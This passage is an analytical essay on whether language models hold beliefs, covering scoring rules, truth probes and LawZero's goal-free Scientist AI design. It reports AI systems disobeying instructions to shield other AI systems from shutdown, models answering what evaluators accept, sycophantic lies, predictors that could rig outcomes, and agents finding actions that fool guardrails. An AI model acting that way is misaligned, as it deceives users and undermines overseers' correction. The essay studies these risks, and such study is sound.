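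Hofweber and colleagues may have been too strict about models trained only on text. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) points out that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, yet people track the truth in some areas. If an ultimate goal other than truth ruled out a standard of truth, human beliefs would lack one too. The theory of functions avoids this result, because a heart's function is to pump blood even though hearts spread by helping animals reproduce. Likewise, if a state in a model improves prediction by tracking who won a match, its function is to track who won. Where a popular myth predicts the text better than the facts do, no state acquires the function of tracking the facts. Text prediction would then give a model a standard of truth only on some subjects.

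### Two identical files

The best-known objection to this theory is the swampman thought experiment, in which lightning strikes a swamp and by chance assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. The copy greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy. But it has no history of evolution or learning, so on this theory its inner states have no functions and it believes nothing. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of colleagues, in which this objection was their main reason for not accepting the theory.

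Software comes close to making the lightning case real. Suppose one laboratory collects a set of texts because they are true, and another collects the same texts because they are cheap. Both run the same training program with the same random numbers and end up with identical files of weights. Hofweber and colleagues' reasoning implies that the first model may have beliefs and the second doesn't, although no test of either model could reveal the difference. Shanahan thinks the nature of the finished product matters more than the process that made it, and he seems right, at least for anyone who wants to know what a model will do.

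Millikan offered her definition as a theory of what functions are, not as an analysis of what people mean by the word "function", so an imaginary case where the word seems to fit does not refute it. This is a fair defence of using history to explain what counts as a malfunction, but someone choosing between the two files would learn nothing from that explanation.

A model's training history can also fail to settle what its function is. Hofweber and colleagues worry that human feedback connects a model only to what the raters believe. If the raters were right about every training example, the true answers were also the ones they would accept, so training could have selected for truth or for the raters' acceptance.

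In a related result, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee a model that gives its own best estimate, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a model reads weather reports and answers questions about them. Its developers can mark answers about temperature, rain and wind, but not about sunshine, which nobody measures. One model might always give its own best estimate, while another might give whichever answer it predicts the evaluators would mark as correct. The two can earn identical marks in training and still give different answers about sunshine. The theorem doesn't establish how often training goes wrong.

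### Marking schemes that reward candour

Even when the marker knows the truth, the marking scheme affects what a model learns to report. Discussing this effect requires a measure of how strongly a model believes a claim. Hofweber and colleagues ask the model whether the claim is true, add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and divide by the total probability of yes and no answers. If yes answers have a probability of 0.56, no answers 0.24 and evasive replies the rest, the model's degree of belief is 0.56/0.80, or 0.7.

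Under the logarithmic rule, as with the rain forecaster, candour is best. A forecaster who believes a claim at 0.7 and announces 0.7 expects

0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3 = −0.611.

Announcing 0.5 would give an expected score of −0.693, and announcing 0.9 would give −0.765. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if announcing the probability one actually holds always gives the best expected score. The Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between the announced probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also proper. A rule that sets the score equal to the probability given to the actual outcome isn't proper, although it sounds equally fair.

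| Announced probability | Logarithmic rule (higher is better) | Brier penalty (lower is better) | Probability given to the outcome (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.765 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1 | minus infinity | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Under the last rule, the forecaster should claim to be certain, like the model that learned always to say "heads".

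Text prediction uses the logarithmic scoring rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why this tends to make a model calibrated, so that about 70 per cent of the answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right. If the model gave its favoured answers too much probability as a group, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score, and training would make that change. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

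A calibrated model can still say false things, because it has to turn its probabilities into a sentence. If it has no information about when someone was born, it should spread its probability over the whole year, so almost any date it generates will be wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated model's error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least about the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of the birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. The share of facts that occur once matters because it is a good estimate of how much the text leaves out altogether.

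The later stages of training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests discourage it. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, which is better than abstaining. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

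"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, admitting ignorance earns 0, and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the model is 70 per cent confident, the expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should admit ignorance. At 80 per cent, the expected score is 0.2, so it should answer.

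Right-or-wrong grading raises a difficulty for the view that training for truth is enough. It rewards only true answers, so it makes truth the standard about as directly as any scheme could, but a model trained this way still learns to answer as if it knows when it doesn't.

### Looking for truth inside the model

Hofweber and colleagues concede that their measure of belief would fail for a model that could lie, since it relies on the model's replies. Other researchers instead record a model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it runs) while it processes true and false statements. They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations which statements are true, then test it on new statements. They often score the probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

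Learning to predict text could plausibly lead a model to represent truth in a way that a probe can detect. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny one-layer network on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later, it began to separate true from false in its activations, which improved its predictions because a text that has been wrong so far will probably be wrong again. They also found supporting evidence in full-sized models.

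*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough recent test, mainly on the open model Llama-3.3-70B. The test covered five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. Probes scored above 0.95 on the kind they were trained on and also worked well on the other four.

They then tested the probes on flattery. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after adding the user's preferred answer and a made-up user biography, such as one that mentioned a doctorate in mathematics. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted it as a sycophantic lie. Probes trained on the ordinary statements scored about 0.55, hardly better than guessing. Some of these answers may not have been lies, though. A person might sensibly defer to a mathematician too, and if the model's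 estimate changed, there was no lie for the probe to detect.

The probes did equally badly when the model was prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement counted as the lie. A probe trained on those cases scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, well below chance, as one would expect if it had partly learned to recognise literal truth but with the labels reversed.

A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each kind, so they share a signal, although probes trained on one kind can miss it. The later stages of training seem to make this signal harder to find. Probes trained on factual, logical and fictional statements scored 0.74 on flattery in the version of the model that had only learned to predict text, compared with 0.62 in the finished chat model.

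Probes are most useful where a model's own probabilities mislead. On TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports scores of 0.80 to 0.94 for probes and 0.44 to 0.64 for methods that rely on the model's output. The gap nearly disappears on ordinary questions. These probes were trained on answers that people had labelled as right or wrong, so they could have scored well by detecting features typical of popular myths. Their high scores therefore do not establish that the models contain more accurate information than their answers express. A method that finds its direction without labels scored lower, at 0.54 to 0.85.

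Other studies find that probes depend on surface features. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tested four families of models and concluded that the models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance. In medical question answering, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that probes mostly kept working when the register changed, but could fail when the statements were negated or came from a different collection of texts.

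A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, someone could work out from the ripples what word the letters spelled, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Researchers can test whether a model uses the information by changing its activations and seeing how its behaviour changes. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. A probe could read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When researchers edited those activations, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board.

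The results for truth in general are much weaker. When Ying and colleagues pushed a smaller Llama model along directions specific to one kind of truth, the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong one's rose by about 5 per cent on average. Pushing it along the direction common to all kinds lowered the ratio by about 7 per cent. Researchers may therefore be able to read the general signal even though it does little to guide the model's answers. These are open models well behind the current best, and stronger ones may differ. So far, the evidence suggests that models have many partly overlapping internal signals of truth, and it gives little support to the idea that a single one determines their answers.

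### Correct so far, and no further

If training does make truth the standard for some of a model's states, those states can be mistaken without the model doing anything about it. Coelho Mollo and Millière's own example of a state with such a standard is the firing of a cell in the visual cortex whose function is to detect edges. If the cell fires when there is no edge, that is an error, but the cell has no concern for accuracy and does nothing to check or correct it.

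Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who believes a claim at 0.7 expects to score −0.611 by reporting that belief honestly. If they could find out the answer first, they would report it with certainty and score 0. Looking would therefore raise their expected score by 0.611, which is also the value of the information to the active inference agent deciding whether to walk to the window. So a proper scoring rule gives a reason to look to anyone who has the option. A model never has that option during text prediction, so this training can't strengthen a habit of looking. Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme has the same limit, since a model can earn full credit for candour by saying "I don't know" without trying to find out.

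In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan explained that he had never meant to say such systems cannot have beliefs. He was concerned with when the word "belief" fits. In his example, someone is asked whether a pot across the room is full of water, walks over, looks in and reports back. Shanahan takes scenes like this to be the ordinary setting for talk of belief. A simple chatbot can't go and check, but he thinks the word fits better as systems gain the ability to see, fetch web pages, run code or control a robot.

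Developers can train a model to look for evidence as well as to answer correctly, by setting questions that it can answer only if it opens the right file or runs the right test. But the model would learn to do this by choosing among actions for what they might reveal, and this is the kind of agency that, on this view, a standard of truth does not require.

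## The case for an accurate predictor with no goals

Someone who only wants honest answers may prefer a system without that agency. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear a case against it, because having something to gain can bias anyone's reading of the evidence. LawZero's researchers likewise think a stake in outcomes makes an AI's answers less trustworthy, so the most truthful system would have no stake at all. According to the body claim, a maintenance robot that has damaged a pump will care what happened only if it has something to lose, but LawZero's researchers would see that stake as a reason to doubt its report.

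*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system without such a stake, called Scientist AI. It would explain the world from observations and would not act in it to imitate or please people. The paper attributes the untrustworthiness of today's models to both main stages of their training. Text prediction teaches a model to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation, and RLHF rewards responses for their effect on raters. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio gave the example of "peer-preservation", in which AI systems disobey instructions to protect other AI systems from shutdown. He thinks imitation is the more likely cause, because protecting one's own kind is very human and it is unclear how protecting another system would help a model.

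The researchers' ideal is a predictor that works like the laws of physics. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that gravity pulls an apple down in the same way whatever the moral character of the person asleep under the tree. Bengio also gives the example of a climate model, whose forecast stays the same even if people will respond to it foolishly.

### Who said what

Before training, a program rewrites each source as a statement that is certainly true, a step LawZero calls contextualisation. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, can become the true statement that Bengio said "Hello!" Only direct measurements, proven statements and the outputs of programs that have been run keep the plain factual form. Everything else, including the claims in scientific papers, becomes a record of which source said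 it and when.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) takes an example from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared. The rewritten record states only that the society made this claim in 2025. Whether the claim is true becomes a latent variable, which the system cannot observe and has to infer.

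Fornasiere and colleagues ask what would happen if the internet filled up with text saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary text predictor would learn to say so too. A system that infers the truth from who said what would instead update its odds:

odds of flat after the posts = odds of flat before × *P*(posts | flat) / *P*(posts | round).

Suppose the predictor treated every flat-Earth post as coming from a separate witness who was 10 per cent more likely to write it if the Earth really was flat. A thousand posts would then multiply the odds of a flat Earth by 1.1¹⁰⁰⁰, which is more than 10⁴¹. But if the posts come from a group that is equally likely to write them whatever the Earth's shape, the odds don't change, and the predictor learns only about the group. The group is also the better explanation for the posts, because a round Earth fits everything else in the data.

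The labels alone do not produce this result, because they only record who spoke and when. The system still has to infer that a thousand speakers got their belief from one another. Bengio expects training to achieve this, since it rewards explanations that fit the data as a whole. When his interviewer objected that current models rarely adopt conspiracy theories, he agreed but said they do pick up biases that most people share.

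Outside mathematics, computing and science, almost nothing in the data has the factual form. The designers therefore require the system to give a probability that X is true whenever it explains why someone claimed X. Bengio says the verified facts are there mainly to teach the system the factual form. A theorem has no bearing on psychology, but it helps the system distinguish questions about the world from questions about what people say. A user can then ask in the factual form whether a politician took a bribe, and should get a probability rather than an imitation of what a commentator would write.

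This is the easiest part of the design to doubt. On subjects where the system never sees a verified fact, the factual form could come to mean "what a careful expert would say", much as the model in Friedl and colleagues' weather example could learn to say what its evaluators would accept. Bengio and colleagues reply that this substitute meaning would fit the data less well across translations, paraphrases and contradictions. They call this an assumption that researchers should test, and accept that a network could also hold beliefs it never expresses in words.

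### Averaging over theories

The network that learns from these records is called the Predictor. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior,

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ).

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context given with the question, and *D*ₙ is the set of *n* training records. The prior, *P*₀, assigns a probability, before any data arrive, to every causal theory of the world that can be written as a program, with higher probabilities for shorter theories. Each theory then gains or loses weight according to how well it explains the records, and the answer to a question is the weighted average of the theories' predictions.

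Suppose theories A and B both fit every past measurement, but A gives a new alloy a 90 per cent chance of being a superconductor and B gives it 10 per cent. If the theories are equally simple, they get equal weight and the predicted chance is 50 per cent. If B takes three more bits to write down than A, and the prior halves with each extra bit, A gets eight-ninths of the weight and the predicted chance rises to 81 per cent. Nobody has tested the alloy in either case, so the difference comes entirely from a preference for simplicity.

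Bengio and colleagues call the posterior honest because its answers depend only on the prior, the available theories and the data, not on what the answers will lead to. An honest answer in this sense can still be wrong. Nobody can calculate the exact posterior over so many statements, so the Predictor is a neural network that starts from random weights and learns to approximate the posterior. Its training penalty reaches zero only if it matches the posterior on every question.

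A second component, the Explainer, generates hypotheses relevant to a question. Suppose someone asks whether a bridge will close tomorrow. The Explainer might generate the hypothesis that inspectors have found a crack. The Predictor assigns this hypothesis a probability of 0.2, and assigns closure a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.05 if it is false. The probability of closure is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, and the user can see the reasoning.

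Fornasiere and colleagues say that the Explainer, which they call the generator, can produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the Predictor judges them fairly, much as a court can hear a biased advocate. But advocates also mislead by leaving things out. If the Explainer never mentioned a crack, the Predictor would have to rely on a quick estimate, which might be worse.

### What gets out

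The Scaffold, which is ordinary computer code, releases or withholds each answer. It uses the Predictor as a guardrail, to estimate the probability of a specified harm if the system gives the answer and if it gives no answer. The Scaffold converts each probability *p* to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more. Bengio says society should choose the threshold.

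Using log-odds makes the guardrail strictest about rare harms. An answer that raises the probability of a disaster from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent raises the log-odds by 1.10. An answer that raises the probability from 30 to 31 per cent adds five times as much probability but raises the log-odds by only 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the Scaffold would block the first answer and release the second.

The rule also assumes that not answering is the safe option, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. That seems reasonable when someone asks how to make a bomb, but not when a paramedic asks about a drug dose.

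The same check can apply to another system's actions. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes a software patch, and the Predictor estimates the patch's likely benefits and harms before anyone installs it. The paper recommends combining these estimates with independent checks, which makes sense because a guardrail that relies on the Predictor's risk estimates will share their errors.

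### Training that ignores consequences

Bengio thinks a system with a stake in being right would be dangerous even if it had no stake in its own survival. If it were rewarded for accurate predictions throughout its future, it could earn more reward by misleading people into giving it more computing power, or by making the world easier to predict, in the extreme case by getting people to kill one another.

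Under the logarithmic scoring rule, an uncertain forecaster can reach the best possible score either by looking up the answer before reporting or by making the claim true. A system trained to maximise its future score would therefore gain as much from causing the outcome as from investigating it.

LawZero's remedy is consequence invariance, which means that training must not reward, penalise or select a Predictor for the effects its answers have, or would be expected to have, once people use them. The Predictor learns only from a fixed set of records. The rule applies to the developers as well as the algorithm. If they saved ten versions of the network, released them all and kept the one whose forecasts turned out best, they would be selecting for influence over events as well as for accuracy. They may record what happened after a release and use it to train a later version, but only as ordinary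 data.

The Predictor still has to learn about consequences, including those of its own forecasts. During training it answers questions such as "What would happen if this forecast were issued?", with the forecast treated as an intervention. Training penalizes it if its answer differs from the posterior, but not if the forecast would cause a disaster. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering these hypothetical questions accurately remains an open problem. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out that some forecasts are also self-fulfilling, so several answers would be consistent and the Scaffold would have to choose among them.

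Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using symmetry. If heads and tails were swapped in every future coin toss, the past would stay the same and the new future would be just as probable as the old one. A training process that ignores consequences should therefore treat a Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike. A process that rewarded Predictors for bringing about heads would fail this test, because after the swap it would have to reward them for bringing about tails.

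In a worked example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and the Predictor's forecast of the next step influences which way it goes. A Predictor with mirror symmetry between left and right cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 must be matched by an equal pull towards −5. But it could hold the number at 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. They acknowledge that a symmetry does not protect against goals that it leaves unchanged. They also say that it is hard to tell from a system's behaviour whether its training had the required property.

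The researchers expect no goals to develop at any stage of training. They argue that a network with random weights has no coherent goals at the start, because pursuing a goal in a complicated world takes many coordinated choices. The posterior at the end of training has none either, since it only weighs theories by the evidence. Training never rewards a goal in between, so one could appear only by accident.

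### A theorem about bad luck

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the probability of such an accident. They call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than an allowed amount, compared with a system that never answers. They then sort all possible Predictors into bands by training loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior.

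According to the theorem, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R* at every step of training. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when the network's weights are still random, and *C* is the largest factor by which training increases that share within a band. For example, if one Predictor in a trillion was dangerous at the start and training could make dangerous ones a thousand times more common, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

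The proof takes only a few lines, because the theorem assumes that *C* is finite and does not bound either number. The researchers argue separately that both are small. They expect *C* to be small because consequence invariance means training does not favour dangerous Predictors, and *R* to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio compared this to winning at Go with random moves. If one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred moves, the chance of playing well throughout is 10⁻²⁰⁰.

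The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Gradually harming a hundred healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge a hundred critical messages to each of them. If a Predictor had a 1% chance of making each of these 10,000 mistakes independently, the chance of making them all would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

But a neural network's mistakes are often not independent. A Predictor that had wrongly learned that encouragement is always harmless might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason, and a single misconception is far more probable than 10,000 separate mistakes. Bengio and colleagues say that their figure is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independence. They also acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if networks of similar accuracy vary a lot in the directions that contain the harmful errors. Nobody can calculate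 *R* or *C* directly. Finding many dangerous Predictors in one band would refute a claim that *R* is small, but failing to find them would not prove it.

The theorem covers only harm that comes from the Predictor's hidden goals. It does not cover deliberate misuse, mistakes due to missing data, rigged training data, or interactions between several Predictors. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may be wrong. A Predictor trained on the medical knowledge of 1900 might have approved asbestos in schools and would still have counted as safe under the theorem. Many small risks that pass the guardrail one at a time could also add up, so anyone using the system has to show separately that the total stays within the limit.

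The whole argument also depends on contextualisation. The paper sets out requirements for it but no finished algorithm, so someone still has to build a program that can sort the internet into measurements and mere claims with few mistakes.

The case is mostly theoretical so far. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero planned to train small models from scratch, with fewer than about 10 billion weights, and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It also planned to retrain larger existing models on contextualised data. Retraining is much cheaper, but it loses the mathematical guarantee, which requires starting from random weights.

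### Two theories and no experiment

Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that when two theories tie, their system averages over them and "rests in that ambiguity". It has no drive to settle the question by intervening in the world, and users cannot give it one. If asked about the alloy, it would keep answering 50 per cent for years, even if a laboratory could settle the question in an afternoon.

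An accurate predictor with no goals tracks the truth without seeking it, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that seeking the truth requires agency. When its designers removed the agency, they also removed the truth-seeking, as we would expect if the claim were true.

The loss was also hard to avoid. A system that maximises its future score has as much incentive to rig a result as to investigate it, and consequence invariance removes both incentives. A designer could try to keep only the incentive to investigate, by rewarding the system for looking and not for interfering, but the system would then be choosing actions based on what they would reveal.

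If the Predictor works, though, it will count against some stronger views. Its answers would be right or wrong even though it had no goal, contrary to Sutton's argument that a system without a goal has nothing to be right or wrong about. It would also count against the view that language models make errors because they don't care about truth, since the Predictor would care about nothing and still be more reliable than those models.

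The Explainer makes it harder to say that the system does not inquire, because inquiry can consist of reasoning alone, as it did for Descartes. The Explainer can generate proof sketches until the Predictor assigns a high probability to a conjecture. Bengio and colleagues would also let the Scaffold search databases and run simulations to answer a question. They add that if a trained component chooses the searches, a search should count as successful when it makes the answer more accurate, regardless of its other effects on the world.

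A component like this seeks the truth, at least modestly, but whether it is an agent depends on the definition. It is hardly goal-directed by LawZero's definition, because it has no preference about how the world turns out. By Chai and Railton's, it has a goal, chooses among options and learns from the results. It resembles the weather service's program for deciding where to launch balloons. The claim that seeking the truth requires agency therefore holds if agency includes choosing what to look up, but it is doubtful if an agent must have preferences about what happens outside the inquiry.

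Fornasiere and colleagues do not want human scientists to imitate their system. They write that the questions and interests that affect people's lives rightly shape human science, and that this partiality is part of being responsible. They call the system a disinterested witness. It answers questions, but someone else has to decide which ones are worth asking. A chemist who asks the Predictor about the alloy, gets 50 per cent and goes to the laboratory is seeking the truth with its help.

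Bengio said in the 2025 talk that in humans we cannot disentangle agency and desires from understanding, and he gave this as a reason to stop using human intelligence as a template for AI. Human brains evolved to understand the world and to get things from it at the same time, so it would be surprising if the two were easy to separate in us. Supporters of the agency claim could cite the human case, but it is weak evidence about a machine built only to understand the world.

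### Putting the agent back

Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, said the biggest practical objection to Scientist AI had long been that people want agents and Scientist AI isn't one. Bengio's answer in April 2026 was to build an agent out of the Predictor. For each possible action, the system would estimate the probability that it would both achieve the user's goal and meet a safety goal. The system could then choose the action with the highest probability.

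The same method can choose experiments. Testing the alloy would yield an expected 0.53 bits of information about whether theory A or theory B is true, while measuring something the theories agree on would yield none. The Predictor can supply the probabilities for this calculation without having the goal of learning the result. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that predictions could be turned into experimental designs, so scientific discovery would not need agents trained by reinforcement learning. They may be right that reinforcement learning is unnecessary, but a system that picks the most informative test and carries it out is acting to find something out, and Bengio agrees that this makes it an agent. He calls even the guardrail "a kind of agentic thing", because it makes decisions to avoid harm.

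The danger is that an agent searching for effective actions will find ones that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. Bengio plans to have the same network choose the actions and estimate their risks, and to train it for both jobs together. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, so that the system could reject actions whose risks it cannot estimate well. Training would avoid optimizing the choice of actions too strongly where the risk estimates are unreliable.

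He believes that the agent can have the same kind of guarantee as the Predictor, namely that it has only a tiny chance of achieving a difficult and harmful goal of its own accord. The theorem published in July 2026 does not cover such agents. Bengio and colleagues leave their design to later work, and warn that training the Predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure towards hidden goals that they set out to remove.

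The extension makes LawZero's position more plausible as an account of inquiry, because the system can now seek the truth by having its agent investigate. The original idea remains as a division of labour in which one part of the system pursues goals and the part that estimates what is true has no stake in them. The maintenance robot could then have plans for tomorrow, while a Predictor with no stake in those plans reported on the pump.

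Such an agent would not need a body, but it is unclear whether it would care about truth. Like Good's agent, it would look for evidence only when its task depended on the answer. It would have a reason to test the alloy if its user wanted a better magnet, but not if the user wanted a holiday booked, in which case theories A and B would stay tied.

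## Whether cause and effect can be learned without acting

A system cannot distinguish between some rival causal theories by observation alone, however long it watches. For example, two switches, A and B, might each be on half the time and match 80 per cent of the time. A might control B through a faulty relay, or B might control A. Both theories predict the same frequencies: both switches on 40 per cent of the time, both off 40 per cent, and each of the two possible mismatches 10 per cent.

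Forcing A on helps distinguish the two hypotheses. If A causes B, B will be on with probability 0.8. If B causes A, forcing A on overrides B's influence on A but doesn't affect B, so B will be on with probability 0.5. Suppose someone forces A on twenty times and finds B on sixteen times. Each "on" is 1.6 times as likely if A causes B as if B causes A, and each "off" is 0.4 times as likely. The odds therefore shift towards A causing B by a factor of 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47.

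A hidden timer that drives both switches could also produce the original record, so there are at least three theories to tell apart.

| Theory | Agreement when nobody interferes | Chance of B on after forcing A on | Chance of A on after forcing B on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A causes B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B causes A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A timer drives both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If B is on in only ten of the twenty trials, A probably doesn't cause B, but someone has to force B as well to find out whether B causes A. A predictor that averages over rival theories, like LawZero's, can't force A or B. If it gave equal weight to A causing B and B causing A, it would assign B a 65 per cent chance of being on when someone forces A on, which is wrong under either theory.

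### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causation, uses different notation for watching and intervening. P(B on | A on) is the chance that B is on when someone sees that A is on, and it is 0.8 under all three theories. P(B on | do(A on)) is the chance that B is on after someone turns A on, and it depends on which theory is true.

A causal model contains a rule for calculating the second kind of probability. In the model, the probability of each combination of settings is a product of factors, one for each variable, giving that variable's probability given its direct causes. If A causes B, the product is P(A) × P(B | A). If B causes A, it is P(B) × P(A | B). The two products are equal as long as nobody interferes. When someone sets A, it no longer depends on its usual causes, so one leaves out A's factor. If A causes B, this leaves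 P(B | A), which is 0.8 when A is on. If B causes A, it leaves P(B), which is 0.5.

Pearl arranges questions in three levels: what goes with what, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) describes a theorem by Elias Bareinboim and colleagues showing that even complete knowledge of what goes with what is almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. Pearl concluded that a machine that only optimises a property of the data it observes, any property, will stay at the first level. If he was right, a model trained to predict text can't learn causes, and Sutton's complaint that such models don't learn what their actions lead to has a mathematical basis.

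### When watching is enough

Observers can sometimes answer causal questions if they know more than the frequencies. Suppose a hospital gives a drug mainly to its sicker patients. Half the patients are severely ill, and 80 per cent of those get the drug, compared with 20 per cent of the mild cases. Among severe cases, 50 per cent recover with the drug and 40 per cent without it; among mild cases, the figures are 90 and 80 per cent. Overall, 58 per cent of treated patients recover, compared with 72 per cent of untreated patients, so the drug looks harmful.

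An analyst who knows that severity is the only thing that affects both treatment and recovery can correct for this with

P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity),

where the sum runs over severe and mild cases. It gives 70 per cent with the drug and 60 per cent without it, so the drug helps. Nobody ran an experiment, but the calculation is only as good as the assumption about severity, which the frequencies alone cannot confirm.

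An event nobody planned can also show what causes what, as an intervention would. Suppose a new cleaner starts leaving A on, so that it is on 90 per cent of the time. If A causes B, the share of time B is on will rise from 50 to 74 per cent, and otherwise it will stay at 50. Someone who knows that the cleaner touches only A can therefore tell whether A causes B just by watching. The physician John Snow used an event like this in London in 1854. Two companies supplied water to the same streets, and one had recently moved its intake upstream of the city's sewage. Snow counted 37 cholera deaths per 10,000 houses among that company's customers and 315 among its rival's.

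The shape of the data can sometimes also show which variable is the cause. If an effect is a curved function of its cause plus independent noise, the cause usually can't be described as a function of the effect plus independent noise. This doesn't help with the two switches, because their record is symmetrical.

Other people's experiments matter most for language models. If an electrician's notebook records that she forced A on twenty times and found B on in sixteen of those trials, anyone who trusts the notebook can shift the odds by the same factor of 47. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental results for somebody who only reads it. The internet is full of such records, including laboratory reports and programmers' accounts of fixing bugs,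 so a model can learn passively from data that somebody produced by acting. Pearl's warning applies to systems whose data contain no interventions or don't show which variables somebody set.

Text also states causal conclusions outright. According to *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026), a language model's causal knowledge tracks real causes because the people who wrote its training text understood those causes. Critics have called such models "causal parrots", which repeat causal facts but can't discover any. Facts learned from others still count as knowledge, and most people know about Antarctica only in this way, but repeating such facts doesn't show that a model could work out a causal structure nobody has described.

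### The kittens in the carousel

A learner might need to produce its own data, even if data from elsewhere are equally good. Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) tested this idea in a kitten experiment that Paolo and colleagues cite in support of embodied AI. They raised ten pairs of kittens mostly in the dark and put each pair in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten walked around in a harness. Bars and chains moved the other, which sat in a gondola, in the same way, so both received roughly the same visual stimulation.

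Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just below it on one side and a deep drop on the other. The kittens that had walked stepped onto the shallow side in all twelve of their trials. The carried kittens chose it only about half the time, as if they could not tell the sides apart. But after 48 hours of moving freely in a lit room, the carried kittens behaved normally, so the carousel had only delayed the skill.

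Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) review later research in *Rediscovering Richard Held*. In one experiment, Held's group let kittens use one eye while they walked and the other while they were carried. The kittens passed the cliff test with the eye they had used while walking but failed it with the other. This rules out the explanation that being carried had simply made them reluctant to move. It does not rule out that they paid less attention while being carried, when they could use only the eye that later failed the test.

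Other researchers had trouble reproducing the carousel result. One group suspected that the carried kittens were bored. It let some kittens that could not walk watch toy cars race around a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Kittens in both groups learned to see the drop, while kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. The go-cart drivers still controlled their own movement, but the kittens watching the cars did not, so walking was apparently not essential. By the 1970s, most researchers thought that moving oneself helps with this kind of learning but isn't necessary.

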